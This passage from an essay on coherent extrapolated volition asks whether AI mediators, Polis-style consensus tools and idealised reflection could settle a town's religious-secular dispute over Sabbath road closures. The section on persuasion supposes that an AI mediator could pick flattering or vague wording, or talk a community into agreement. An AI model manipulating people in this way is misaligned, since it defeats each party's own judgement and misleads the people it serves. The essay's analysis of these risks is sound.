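Tang thought blending could prepare the way for CEV, if CEV is achievable at all, and that any extrapolation could then start from groups of like-minded people instead of individuals. plex liked the idea of people doing a little of CEV's work by hand, but feared that two centuries of blending might produce a world that would horrify people today, and that competition would favour AI systems that paid less attention to humans.

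Zhukeepa, a writer on LessWrong, hopes a similar process could reconcile the world religions, as he told a sceptical friend, Ben Pace, in their 2024 *Extended Interview with Zhukeepa on Religion*. He believes the mystical traditions of Judaism, Christianity, Islam, Buddhism and Hinduism converge on the same metaphysics, and he wants to write a mathematical "Rosetta Stone" that translates between them. An online platform would then help its users combine their beliefs and preferences, and eventually extend to everyone. He compared this to the parable of the blind men and the elephant, in which each man touches one part of the animal and takes it for the whole.

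Zhukeepa makes a far stronger claim than Tang, who needs the town's residents only to find an arrangement they can all accept. He needs them to find out that they were describing the same elephant. His synthesis also leaves out some beliefs. He said that people who picture hell as a hot place where souls stay for ever are simply wrong, and he expected attachment to particular religions to fade. He hopes to work mainly with religious pluralists, who regard their faith as one of many paths. A resident who believes that hers is the only true path would say that the synthesis had dropped the essence of her view, so it would fail Goertzel and Pitt's test. Her objection matters a great deal because people like her are often the ones who want the road closed.

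### How Polis works

Polis is open-source software that collects opinions from large groups and looks for statements that people on different sides support. The organiser, called the convener, starts a conversation with some short statements. Participants see them one at a time and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add statements of up to 140 characters but can't reply to one another, which prevents arguments in reply threads.

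The software arranges the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It then uses principal component analysis to reduce the table to a two-dimensional map on which people who vote alike appear close together. To find clusters on the map, it assigns each person to the nearest of several centre points, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats. The groups come from the votes, so nobody has to say which community they belong to.

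Finally, Polis estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement and multiplies the shares. Suppose it finds two groups in the town, which happen to match the religious and secular communities.

| Statement | Religious group agrees | Secular group agrees | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Close the road for the whole Sabbath** | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| **Build a safer crossing near the synagogue** | 60% | 60% | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |

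If the groups are the same size, total support is 50 per cent for the closure and 60 per cent for the crossing. A simple poll would show them fairly close, but the crossing's score is four times as high. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that the multiplication lets even one small group keep a statement's score low if its members unite against it. This protects a minority only if the software recognises it as a group, and the score can vary a lot depending on how the software divides people into groups.

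*The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) shows that multiplying approval rates can also favour a statement that most of the larger group does not approve of. Suppose one group has 70 members, another has 30, and 60 people in total approve of a statement. If 60 per cent of each group approve, the score is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. If all of the small group and 30 members of the large group approve, the score is 1 × 3/7, or about 0.43, so the statement with uneven support wins. A rival platform, Remesh, uses the lowest approval rate in any group, so it gives the evenly supported statement 0.6 and the other 0.43.

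High scores are common when people already broadly agree. Anthropic and its partners used Polis to ask about a thousand Americans how an AI chatbot should behave. According to *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), participants submitted 275 statements, which scored 0.64 on average. A statement would get that score if 80 per cent of each of two groups approved of it.

### What vTaiwan achieved

The best-known use of Polis was by vTaiwan, a consultation process that volunteers and government officials set up in the mid-2010s. One of its first subjects was how to regulate Uber. Tang described in a 2016 post, later excerpted in Nishio's *How has the discussion on Uber evolved in vTaiwan?*, how four opinion groups merged into two within days. Participants then kept rewording their statements to win votes from the other side. MIT Technology Review reported that they ended with seven statements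 that almost everyone approved. One was that private passenger vehicles should be registered, and another was that a driver should be free to work for several fleets.

Tang took these to face-to-face talks with Uber, taxi drivers and experts, and the government adopted similar rules. Tang explained in a later interview that Uber now operates as a registered taxi fleet and doesn't charge less than the metered fare. Conventional taxis no longer have to be yellow and may raise their prices when demand is high. Under the same law, rural carers can form co-operatives to drive elderly people to hospital.

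Tang's 2016 post called the result vTaiwan's coherent blended volition. The final rules fit that description well, because each side kept much of what it cared about. But the voting alone is hard to reconcile with what Goertzel and Pitt wanted. They singled out Twitter's 140-character limit as an obstacle to deep exchange, and Polis has the same limit. In *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations from several countries, the median participant's first session lasted about four minutes and included 28 votes. Only about 8.5 per cent of participants demonstrably came back for a second session. In the Uber case, Polis identified the promising statements, and much of the blending probably happened in the talks that followed.

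By 2018, vTaiwan had discussed more than 26 topics, and 20 of them had contributed to government action, by organiser Shuyang Lin's count in *vTaiwan shows how democracy can be helped by technology*. But the former legislator Jason Hsu, who helped create the process, said that nobody had used it for a major decision since 2018. Noveck's *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* reports that he blamed this on the government having no duty to adopt the results, so legislators didn't take them seriously. Volunteers now run vTaiwan without direct government support, according to People Powered's *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI*.

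If the town council can ignore whatever the residents agree on, a community that expects the council to side with it has little reason to take part. The council could promise in advance to hold a vote on any proposal that both communities support, or to explain publicly if it refuses.

vTaiwan's record is also a weak guide to religious disputes. Participedia, an online database of public participation, notes that the government used it largely for the digital economy. Religion did appear in the Uber debate, but only because, as Tang recalled, local temples and churches were among those giving people lifts.

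### AI mediators

Polis can only choose among statements that people have written, but a language model can write new ones. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tested a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas.

Members of a small group wrote down their opinions on a question of British public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafted several statements. Another predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and the system used these rankings to pick a winner in a simulated election. The members read the winning statement and wrote criticisms, which the system used to produce a revised version.

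The experiments involved 5,734 people. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of a human mediator 56 per cent of the time, though the mediator was another participant and not a professional. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average after the discussions. The successful statements followed the majority but also included points from dissenters. An online citizens' assembly of about 200 people, chosen to reflect the British population, produced similar results. The effects were modest but real, and few participants would have felt that the questions put their faith at stake.

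The trial closest to a religious conflict came a year later. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground Between Israeli and Palestinian Peacebuilders* (Konya et al., 2025) describes a process that combined language models with Remesh's kind of scoring. Around 138 people took part between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. They produced joint statements, including demands to world leaders, and at least 84 per cent of the participants on each side supported them. That is impressive in wartime, but everyone involved already worked for peace. A similar exercise in the town would invite the residents who already attend interfaith breakfasts and leave out the man who parks dumpsters across the road. The process also did not decide who should control a holy place.

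Other researchers have used religion as a label. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) scored responses by their lowest approval among groups defined by age, gender, race, party and religion. In the town, this would guarantee the religious residents a say even if Polis failed to detect them as a cluster. In one of the tests in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026), a language model received short profiles of twenty simulated voters, including their religion, and picked the statement most likely to bridge their differences. A model can learn very little from the word "Catholic" in a profile about what that person would refuse to give up.

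Much of the newest work concerns how statements are scored. Blair and colleagues criticised Polis and Remesh for dividing people into groups only once. A town may split one way over the Sabbath and another way over rents, and a single division will miss one of the splits. They proposed measuring how often each pair of people who approve of a statement disagree about other statements. A pair who disagree on eight of ten other statements add 0.8 to the statement's score, and a pair who disagree on one add 0.1, before an adjustment for the numbers of people and statements. On votes from French presidential elections and from Polis, the new measures were much less sensitive to missing votes than Polis's own method. The researchers did not test whether people treat each other any better after reading statements chosen this way.

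These experiments show that software can find statements that divided groups will support on many public questions. None of them asked religious and secular people to settle a dispute over something that one side held sacred, so there is reasonable hope but very little direct evidence that software could help with the Sabbath road.

### Vagueness, agendas and persuasion

A statement can win broad support because it commits nobody to anything. According to the scoring guide for *Agora* (2026), a system that teaches people to find consensus by practising with AI characters, a statement like "the wage should be fair" may be popular but should get low marks for quality, while a detailed proposal may deserve high marks and have little support. "The road should have fair hours" would have the same problem. Sunstein's agreements left out the reasons but specified the outcome, so people could act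 on them, whereas a vague statement leaves the outcome unsettled too.

Statements on Polis also win agreement easily. Gelauff found that about 82 per cent of those with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. Vague statements can be defended as a starting point for talks. "The government should set up a fair regulatory regime" was among the seven in the Uber case, but so was the more specific call to register vehicles, and negotiators turned both into law. The town could require every statement to name hours, streets or sums of money before it counts as an agreement. Support would fall, but the council would learn more from the statements that people still agreed on.

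Conveners can shape a result without anyone lying. They choose whom to invite and what to ask first. In Gelauff's sample, they wrote a median of 23 statements before the conversation opened. Across most of the sample, they also rejected nearly half of the statements participants submitted, without telling the participants. If the council asks only about closing hours, nobody can vote on whether the town should recognise the Sabbath.

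The software's designers have similar power. Polis always sorts participants into two to five groups, so its results cannot show that a town has no real divisions, or that it has seven groups. When Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes, he got the same number as Polis in 70 of 112 conversations. The rule for choosing which statement to show next also favours popular statements. After ten votes, a statement that everybody accepted gets 121 times the weight of one that everybody rejected, if the two are otherwise alike. A bug disabled this rule between March 2025 and July 2026.

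There is some evidence that conveners don't simply suppress statements they dislike. The statements they rejected had received more passes than comparable ones, but not significantly more disagreement, possibly because many were confusing or off topic. Participants also disagreed more with conveners' opening statements than with statements from other participants. Committees and parliaments also need someone to set the agenda, and Polis often provides data that outsiders can check. The town could have each community appoint a moderator, publish every rejected statement with the reason, and let both sides analyse the votes.

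Counting votes also hides people's reasons. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that ranking preferences makes a reasoned disagreement look like a difference in taste. Polis would record that a resident disagrees with Saturday opening, but not whether she fears for her daughter's faith or objects to the cost. A blend that addresses one of these worries may do nothing for the other. The Habermas Machine does better here because people write out their opinions and criticisms.

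An AI that writes well may also talk people into agreeing. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Those systems were used to persuade, whereas a mediator's task is to describe what a group already shares, and that difference offers some protection. But a system that picks the draft people are most likely to endorse will also pick flattering or vague wording if it wins endorsement, and readers may be unable to tell. Researchers could test this by giving similar groups mediators with opposite hidden leanings, then checking whether the groups reach different conclusions.

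Persuasion is a particular danger for blended volition because the only safeguard is each party's judgement that the blend keeps enough of its view. A machine that could talk a community into that judgement would defeat the safeguard. The town can at least require a waiting period. If a religious resident accepts a statement after an evening with a fluent AI mediator, she should have a few weeks to discuss it with her family and rabbi, without the machine, before her agreement counts.

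## Would more knowledge and reflection bring the groups together?

After a few weeks with her family and her rabbi, the resident might change her mind about the statement she accepted. Extrapolated volition depends on what she would want after a far longer process, if she knew more and could think faster. It can give the town common ground only if her secular neighbours would want similar things after the same process.

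### The case for convergence

Much moral disagreement rests on mistakes about facts. In an example from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, two people disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different consequences. Other people share principles but reason badly from them, and would change their conclusions if shown the mistake. Nick Bostrom suspected that the human brain is unsuited to philosophy, and that even the most celebrated philosophers are barely capable of it. A much better reasoner might settle questions that people have argued about for centuries.

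People also share a psychology, which they tend to overlook because everyone around them has it too. Yudkowsky thought that a list of commandments makes sense only to a listener who already has human emotions. Religious and secular parents in the town both love their teenagers and fear losing them, and much of the quarrel over the youth centre comes from that fear.

Societies that once defended slavery now condemn it, and many have changed their minds about civil rights and the status of women. Yudkowsky found it chilling that black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus within living memory. He expected later generations to be as horrified by some custom of his own time. His candidates included keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

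### How much the record supports

Moorhouse and MacAskill accept much of this but doubt that it points to lasting agreement. People with very different outlooks value health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks people should get what they prefer can both support a hospital. With vastly more power, the first might create lives of uniform bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second might think nearly worthless. This problem is serious for a superintelligence deciding how to use whole galaxies, but smaller for a town council, which can still make improvements that both communities want.

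People also come to agree because they are pressured to. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a divine revelation against it after intense pressure from the US federal government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Moorhouse and MacAskill treat this as convergence through pressure rather than reflection, which seems right. The case is also evidence that religious commitments can change, since later members came to hold the new view as their own.

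Moral progress is hard to use as evidence because anyone brought up with modern values will see the changes that led to them as progress. Liberal attitudes may have spread because industrial economies favour them, or because the countries that won the big wars happened to be liberal. Some victims of injustice also won their rights by organising and protesting, which the 200 million or so chickens that people slaughter every day cannot do. A better test would be a change of mind that went against the interests of the powerful and the pressure to conform.

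Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people may seem close together only because they have barely begun to reflect, just as two walkers who leave the same spot in different directions are still close after ten metres but not after a hundred miles. This analogy assumes that nothing draws the walkers together. If each takes one-metre steps in random directions, they will typically be about 14 metres apart after a hundred steps and 141 metres apart after ten thousand. But if each step also takes them 1 per cent of the remaining way towards a shared landmark, the gap levels off at about 10 metres, however long they walk. Even a weak common pull, from moral truth or from human nature, would change the result, and the analogy gives no reason to rule one out.

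### Moral truths and free parameters

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main argument is about whether such a pull exists. Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. If it is correct, good reasoners might all come to believe the same things, but Moorhouse and MacAskill expect most people to find the truth weird and doubt that they would act on it. On one theory, believing that an act is wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it. People may then prefer not to find out what is wrong, just as some avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. On the rival theory, a person can believe an act is wrong without having any motive to avoid it, so people may agree that they should give to charity but still keep their money.

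The claim that the truth would seem weird is a guess, but a reasonable one given how the morals of 2000 would have looked in 1800. The gap between belief and motive matters less for common rules than for private sacrifice. A resident who believes she should support the hospice but never gets round to it may still vote for a tax that makes everybody pay. Yudkowsky's definition addresses another part of the gap, because it extrapolates people as they wish they were. A driver would count as caring more about his neighbours' worship if he wished he did, but not otherwise.

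If moral realism is false, there is no moral truth for people to converge on, and where they end up depends on where they start and how they reflect. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that ethics then has many free parameters, which neither facts nor logic can settle. Suppose two people both become classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. They still have to agree on what happiness is, which experiences contain most of it, and what kinds of brain or machine produce it most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill think shared human preferences are far too weak to lead both people to the same answer among an astronomical number of possibilities.

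The town's dispute has free parameters too. Suppose two residents agree on every fact about the road and agree that quiet and free movement both matter. One could still count an hour of quiet for a worshipper as twice as important as sparing a driver an hour's delay, while the other counts them equally.

| Hour of the Sabbath | People who gain quiet | Drivers delayed | Quiet counts double | Quiet counts equally |
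|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Morning prayers** | 300 | 150 | Close (600 against 150) | Close (300 against 150) |
| **Saturday afternoon** | 100 | 150 | Close (200 against 150) | Open (100 against 150) |
| **After midnight** | 10 | 40 | Open (20 against 40) | Open (10 against 40) |

More facts about traffic won't settle the groups' disagreement about the afternoon. But they agree about the other two hours, so their dispute is much smaller than the town's original one.

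People also have to decide how to reflect, including how much to trust their first intuitions, how much to value a simple theory, and how far from their present wishes they are willing to go. Suppose a religious resident believes that God's law binds the whole town, and also that nobody should force another person's conscience. She notices that the two beliefs conflict over the road. Giving up either belief would restore consistency, so consistency alone gives her no reason to keep one rather than the other.

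A realist could reply that one answer is correct and a good enough method would find it. Someone who rejects realism has a harder time saying that, because the suspicion that led her to reject moral truth applies equally to a uniquely correct way of reflecting. That part of the argument is strong, but it rules out less than it first seems to. Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would agree closely enough to reach a future with most of the value it could have, and they think very few futures qualify. Yudkowsky, by contrast, wanted the AI to act only where wishes overlap, and he thought it "quite unlikely" that there was a grand unifying theory of morality to find. Free parameters leave room for a useful overlap, as they do in the table, but it may not include the questions people are fighting over.

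### When "knowing more" decides the dispute

The quarrel over the road is partly about what God commanded. If God did command the Sabbath and "knowing more" includes knowing that, the better-informed versions of the secular residents would learn that they had been wrong, and if there is no God, the better-informed versions of the religious residents would learn that. Either way, extrapolation would decide a central part of the dispute in one community's favor rather than find middle ground. Yudkowsky accepted this result, and his answer to followers of a true scripture was "you're covered". Whether the other community would consent to such a procedure is a separate problem.

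The verdict might settle less about the road than either side expects. In Yudkowsky's story about Fred, who hates Steve, Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. He later learns that such beings are a myth, and his wish to be free of hatred grows stronger. A resident who lost her faith might similarly still want one quiet day a week with her family. Or she might conclude that she had kept the Sabbath only because God commanded it, and start driving on that day. Nobody can stipulate her response the way Yudkowsky stipulated Fred's.

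Secular residents who learned that God exists would also still have questions. They would need to know whether God wants people to keep the Sabbath when they don't believe in it, or when a council forces them to. Rawls's believer thinks forced observance has no religious worth, so she could accept every article of her neighbours' faith and still vote to open the road after prayers.

No machine can observe whether God exists, which is also why the town couldn't bet on it. An AI would have to weigh indirect evidence, including testimony, scripture and religious experience, and believers and atheists disagree about how much each should count.

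Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that many people would accept only a kind of reflection that holds some commitment fixed, such as a religion. They compare this to politicians, who choose advisers to help them carry out their outlook, not to tell them it is mistaken. This is a difficulty for Yudkowsky's definition, which promises to extrapolate people as they would wish. Suppose a resident wants the AI to keep her faith fixed. If it does, she may still disagree with her secular neighbours however much else she learns, and any mistake in her faith becomes permanent. If it overrides her, the procedure has put inquiry above faith before examining any evidence. There is no obviously neutral choice, and in a religious dispute this choice could matter more than any other in the procedure's design.

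Yudkowsky foresaw a related case in which extrapolated humanity would not want a machine without an immortal soul to predict it. He said the attempt should then fail early and harmlessly. Such a failure would leave the town's disagreement unresolved.

### Philosophers and countries

Professional philosophers reflect for a living, so they are a natural group to check for signs that reflection produces agreement. In 2020, 1,785 of them (23 per cent of those invited) completed a survey. They remained split between the main families of moral theory, as 37 per cent favoured virtue ethics, which starts from good character, 32 per cent favoured theories of duty and 31 per cent favoured consequentialism, with some people choosing more than one. They agreed much more about certain practices. Early abortion was permissible, said 82 per cent, and 75 per cent said capital punishment was impermissible.

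That could mean that reflection produces agreement on conduct before agreement on theory, or that similar people become philosophers. Over half of the respondents worked in the United States, and 67 per cent of those who answered the question about God were atheists or leaned that way. The survey cannot show how many of them were atheists before they studied philosophy. Seventy per cent also thought that two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree. If they are right, evidence alone may not end the argument about God.

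Some of the philosophers had answered the same questions in 2009. Among them, support for most positions had shifted by less than two percentage points, and the largest shift was about six. After eleven more years of philosophy, they were about as divided as before, although these are net figures, so changes of mind in opposite directions would cancel out.

Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, analysed answers that 406,185 people in 76 countries gave to the World Values Survey between 1981 and 2022. For each of 40 questions, they put every country's average answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how widely the averages were spread. The spread tended to grow on 27 questions. It grew by 141 per cent on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61 per cent on euthanasia, and 42 per cent on whether children should learn obedience.

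Countries can grow apart for a while even if they are heading the same way. Income per head rose from about $25,000 to $50,000 in both Canada and Hong Kong between 2000 and 2020. Acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap widened from 0.20 to 0.30. Hong Kong might catch up later. But a difference in speed doesn't explain why Australia and Pakistan moved in opposite directions. The share of Australians who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39 to 18 per cent, while the share of Pakistanis rose from 32 to 49 per cent.

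Jackson and Medvedev concluded that globalisation and contact between groups are not enough to make values converge. They also found that the divergence had slowed, that neighbouring countries had become more alike, and that countries with similar religions had more similar values even after allowing for wealth and distance. Disagreement within countries, which is closest to the town's situation, rose in some and fell in others with no general trend. These findings concern how people's values changed as they got richer, moved, watched television and lived under new governments, and very little of that was reflection in Yudkowsky's sense.

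### Analytic thinking and belief in God

Psychologists have tested one small part of reflection. The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of trick questions with a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. For *Reflective thinking predicts disbelief in God across 19 countries* (2025), Ghasemi, Yilmaz and colleagues gave three such questions to 7,771 university students, who also rated their belief in God from 0 to 100. Each extra correct answer was associated with a rating about four points lower.

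The correlation between reflectiveness and religious belief was −0.13, so reflectiveness accounts for less than 2 per cent of the variation in belief. An earlier meta-analysis, *Atheists and agnostics are more reflective than religious believers*, found a correlation of −0.18. The link is real but weak, and it varies between countries. Ghasemi and colleagues note that a previous study found no sign of it in Nigeria, Egypt or Saudi Arabia.

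Experiments have mostly failed to show that thinking harder lowers belief in God. In 2012 the psychologists Will Gervais and Ara Norenzayan showed 57 people pictures of either Rodin's statue *The Thinker* or an ancient discus thrower. Those who saw *The Thinker* then rated their belief in God at 41 on average, against 62 for the others. In *Direct replication of Gervais & Norenzayan (2012)*, Sanchez, Sundermeier and colleagues (2017) repeated the experiment with 941 people at three colleges and online, and found practically no difference. The participants showed a well-known gambling bias in a second test, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the result.

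The failure is weaker evidence about reflection than it seems, because a much larger study had found that looking at *The Thinker* doesn't improve people's scores on the trick questions. Ghasemi and colleagues tried a different prompt, asking a randomly chosen group of students the trick questions before the question about God. Average belief was 50.4 in that group and 51.6 in the other, which is no reliable difference. PsyPost's article *New research challenges the idea that logical thinking diminishes religious belief* describes more recent experiments in which an analytic task also did not readily change people's faith. The task had no effect even among people who see science and religion as opposed. However, *Reflection increases belief in God through self-questioning among non-believers* reports an experiment that did find an effect.

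In the most informative recent work, *Analytic atheism and analytic apostasy across cultures*, Byrd, Stich and Sytsma (2025) studied the religious histories of more than 70,000 people. Those who did better on reflection tests were more likely to have left their childhood religion. Conversion to a religion was rare and unrelated to the scores. Byrd adds that lifelong atheists were not necessarily more reflective than believers. If reflection itself caused people to leave, extrapolation would tend to favour the secular side. But the effects were small, and people who break with their families' religion may become more reflective because they have had to explain themselves.

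Reflection might instead drive the communities apart, if people use it mainly to defend their own group's beliefs. *Cognitive Reflection and Religious Belief* (2025) tested this idea with 580 believers and 594 non-believers. In both groups, more reflective people had weaker religious beliefs, so the study found no sign that reflection made believers more devout. This is modest evidence against polarisation, and it comes from a questionnaire.

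### What better evidence would look like

Ideal reflection would take far longer than any of these studies and would include knowledge that nobody has. A good score on the trick questions shows that someone checks her quick answers, which may have little to do with how she would think after fifty years of study. Asking an AI to predict her conclusions wouldn't solve this problem, because the AI would need a rule for what counts as reflecting well, and people disagree about that rule.

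Sanchez and colleagues suggested following people over time, as researchers already do when they study how college affects religious belief. A study of the town's question would recruit religious and secular people and record what they want done about the road and the youth centre. Participants would then spend a year in serious study, including of the best arguments against their own views. Afterwards, researchers would measure how far apart the two groups are, because average religious belief could fall without bringing them closer together.

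Researchers should also vary the method. Some participants could read the case for faith first and others the case against it, and some could begin from principles while others began from particular cases. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect people to rely on AI advisers with different training and personalities, so researchers could also assign such advisers at random to people with similar views. If participants reached similar conclusions whatever the order, starting point or adviser, the free-parameters argument would be weaker. If they didn't, whoever designed an extrapolation would have to choose one method for everyone, and that choice could decide whether the road closes.

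## What extrapolation would still need from institutions

Suppose the two communities accept that risk and agree to let their extrapolated wishes decide about the road. They still have to share the road next Saturday, because nobody has built a machine that can extrapolate their wishes. They also have to agree on whose wishes to extrapolate, by what method and under whose control, and on what happens where the extrapolated wishes conflict. Extrapolation can't answer these questions before it starts, and the communities could fight over any of them.

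### Promises made before the machine exists

In Yudkowsky's Arbital entry, Alice, Bob and Carol agree now on what Dennis and Evelyn should do with an AI that will exist only later. He suggests that the three set up commitment mechanisms, or checks and balances, to make sure Dennis and Evelyn keep to the plan. An agreement protected in this way would already be a settlement, made before the AI exists.

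It would have to be unusually strong. He wanted a project to build a more limited AI first, so the people who controlled that AI would have enormous power while they still owed everyone else the second AI. If most of them came from one community, the other community would be relying on their promise to build it.

### Who is counted

Yudkowsky would include everyone now alive, and the Arbital entry defends this choice against several alternatives. It argues that animals don't need a vote, because people's extrapolated wishes will protect them if people would care about them on reflection. The dead needn't be included at the start for the same reason, and they can't object to being left out. Infants and members of uncontacted tribes do get a vote, although they can neither help the project nor oppose it. They will live in the future that the AI shapes, ignoring them seems unfair, and the infants'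 relatives might take offence.

These reasons lead to different answers about whom to count. If the purpose is to prevent a fight, the people to count are those who could start one, but a person's power to object shouldn't matter if the purpose is fairness. A religious resident who sees the Sabbath as a covenant binding her ancestors and descendants may find it strange to leave both out of the count.

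The choice could also change the result. Suppose the town has 4,000 religious and 6,000 secular residents, a religious share of 40 per cent. Adding 5,000 secular drivers who regularly pass through reduces that share to 27 per cent. Leaving out the drivers and adding the children whom demographers expect over the next thirty years, say 6,000 religious and 3,000 secular, raises it to 53 per cent. These shares matter because coherence grows with the number of people who agree, although it is not a majority vote.

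Yudkowsky expected the extrapolated population to correct some mistakes about membership, for example by giving chimpanzees citizenship in the next round. But the people in the first count would make that decision, as existing voters do when a country extends the vote. He strongly disliked the proposal to give wiser and kinder people more weight, because programmers who wrote their own definition of wisdom into the search would be "taking over the world by proxy". This objection is a good reason to keep the weights equal, and it applies equally to the programmers' definition of reflection.

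### A wiser self as a stranger

Somebody has to define what makes a person wiser. Yudkowsky pointed out that asking which definition you would choose if you were wiser is circular. He would start with a definition you might choose if you knew more and thought faster, then let that improved version of you refine it, and so on. This avoids the circularity but makes the starting definition very important. He accepted that different reasonable starting points might lead to different final procedures, each best by its own standards, as long as people ended up somewhere good to live. But a resident who regards one of those endpoints as apostasy will strongly object to it.

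A deeper objection is that people may not have a finished set of values that an AI could hold fixed while adding the missing facts. They have conflicting desires, habits and half-formed principles, and reflection partly determines which of them survive. There is then no independent record to use in checking whether a method has preserved someone's values or replaced them.

Suppose a year in a seminary would make a secular resident devout, and a year studying philosophy would make his religious neighbour an atheist. Beforehand, each would call their own year indoctrination, but afterwards they would call it the time they began to see clearly. Their later approval doesn't show which description is right, because successful brainwashing also ends in approval.

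Full knowledge makes the problem worse, since no human brain could hold it. The resident's idealised self would be an enormous mind that had considered every argument and might want things she couldn't understand. She could reasonably see it as a stranger that started from her. Yudkowsky accounts for this with a measure of distance, and would have the AI be more cautious as the distance grows, but the resident couldn't use the measure to tell when the wishes had stopped being hers.

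A person could choose the method of reflection herself, but then her present ignorance would shape everything that followed. If her idealised self chose it, someone would first have to idealise her, just as a town can't settle a dispute over its electoral roll by polling the people on the roll. At some point she has to decide which possible version of herself to trust, and that is partly a decision about what kind of person to become. A believer who accepts only reflection that keeps revelation fixed has made such a decision. It may be a mistake, but predicting what she would think under another method doesn't prove that.

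People who are unsure of their values have much to gain from a process that might improve them. But the process may also abandon what someone with settled convictions now thinks most worth protecting, so extrapolation is least attractive to the people whose disagreement is deepest.

Supporters can reply that a method doesn't have to be exact to be useful. The resident might reflect in many different ways and remain undecided about Saturday afternoons, but end up firmly against letting ambulances get stuck behind a barrier each time. If nearly every plausible version of her rejects something, she has a strong reason to avoid it now.

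### Consent before and after the result

Suppose each community values complete victory at 10, defeat at 0 and a negotiated split at 6. They can take the split now or sign an agreement to follow the extrapolated result, which will favour one of them completely.

| Each side's confidence that reflection will vindicate it | Expected value of signing | Value of the split | What both sides prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
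| **90%** | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 6 | Signing |
| **60%** | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 6 | Neither |
| **50%** | 0.5 × 10 = 5 | 6 | The split |

Both sides sign only if each puts its chances of winning above 60 per cent. Their estimates then add up to more than 120 per cent. Since only one side can win, their true chances add up to 100 per cent, so at least one side is overconfident. The two sides in the programmers' parable are in much the same position.

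The case for signing is better if reflection might lead both communities to something they like more than the split. Suppose there is an even chance of common ground worth 8 to each, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. Signing is then worth

0.5 × 8 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 = 6.5

Each side can prefer that to the split without overestimating its chances. With these numbers, a chance of common ground above one in three is enough, so honest consent depends heavily on how likely convergence is.

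Suppose the result leaks and the secular side has won. For the religious community, staying in is now worth 0 and withdrawing is worth 6, so it withdraws if it can. A rumour might be enough, because if the community's confidence fell from 90 to 55 per cent, staying in would be worth only 5.5. The Arbital entry acknowledges that people will find it easier to agree on a procedure before the AI has an answer, or if the AI never tells them. But the town can't keep the answer secret past the first Saturday, when everyone will see whether there are cars on the road.

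Checking the answer in advance may tempt people to override it. In the same entry, ancient Greeks build an extrapolating machine and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle in its prediction. But if they refuse to look, a programming error may turn their world into paperclips. One suggestion is for a single person, the Last Judge, to inspect the result in a room with explosives that go off if she rejects it, so that nothing but her verdict gets out. Both communities would then have to trust the judge, whoever chose her, and whoever built the room.

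Yudkowsky thought the AI should not argue with people or even display its reasoning, because people ought to work out their own philosophies instead of asking a machine for them. That would protect their independence, but it would also leave them little to go on in telling a faithful extrapolation from a programmer's bias. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue for many legitimate centres of oversight for AI instead of a single one. They distinguish a person who authorises an AI to help her live up to her own higher goals from a person who has those goals defined for her by others. This distinction works well for a personal assistant, but one resident's authorisation can't bind her neighbour in a decision about a shared road.

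People accept procedures before they know who will win. A party that loses an election can try again, and a company that loses an arbitration has usually risked only a limited sum. A group that loses in a single extrapolation with permanent effects can't try again, and its losses aren't limited.

Yudkowsky's best reply is that people's extrapolated wishes could replace the starting procedure, perhaps with a legislature or a constitution. He also expected people's votes to come to match their extrapolated wishes as they grew wiser, so that direct voting would gradually take over. If the communities expect such revisions to soften the result, leaving the winner with 9 and the loser with 4, an even chance of winning is worth 6.5 to each, and both can sign with accurate beliefs.

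Extrapolated volition guarantees no protection to a community that loses under it, because Yudkowsky refused to write rights into the starting procedure. The extrapolated population would also make any revisions, and the original rules would determine who belonged to that population and how it reflected, so a community that lost because of those rules could easily lose again when they were revised. Agreeing to the extrapolation would be safer if a court or treaty protected some minimum whatever the result, but the communities would have to negotiate that minimum among themselves as they are now.

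### When the wishes still conflict

Arbital gives two answers for wishes that don't cohere. If everybody wants to avoid being killed but people disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the killing and do nothing about the toppings. If two people want juice and the AI can bring only one kind, it should look for one they both like. If there isn't one, it should toss a coin to decide which person gets a juice they like, and choose one the other doesn't much mind.

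The road is harder for the AI to leave alone, because doing nothing keeps the existing rule in force, which already favours one side. A coin toss would give both communities an equal chance, but it is a bargaining rule that they would have to accept as fair without help from extrapolation. They might reasonably prefer to alternate weeks or trade the road for the youth centre.

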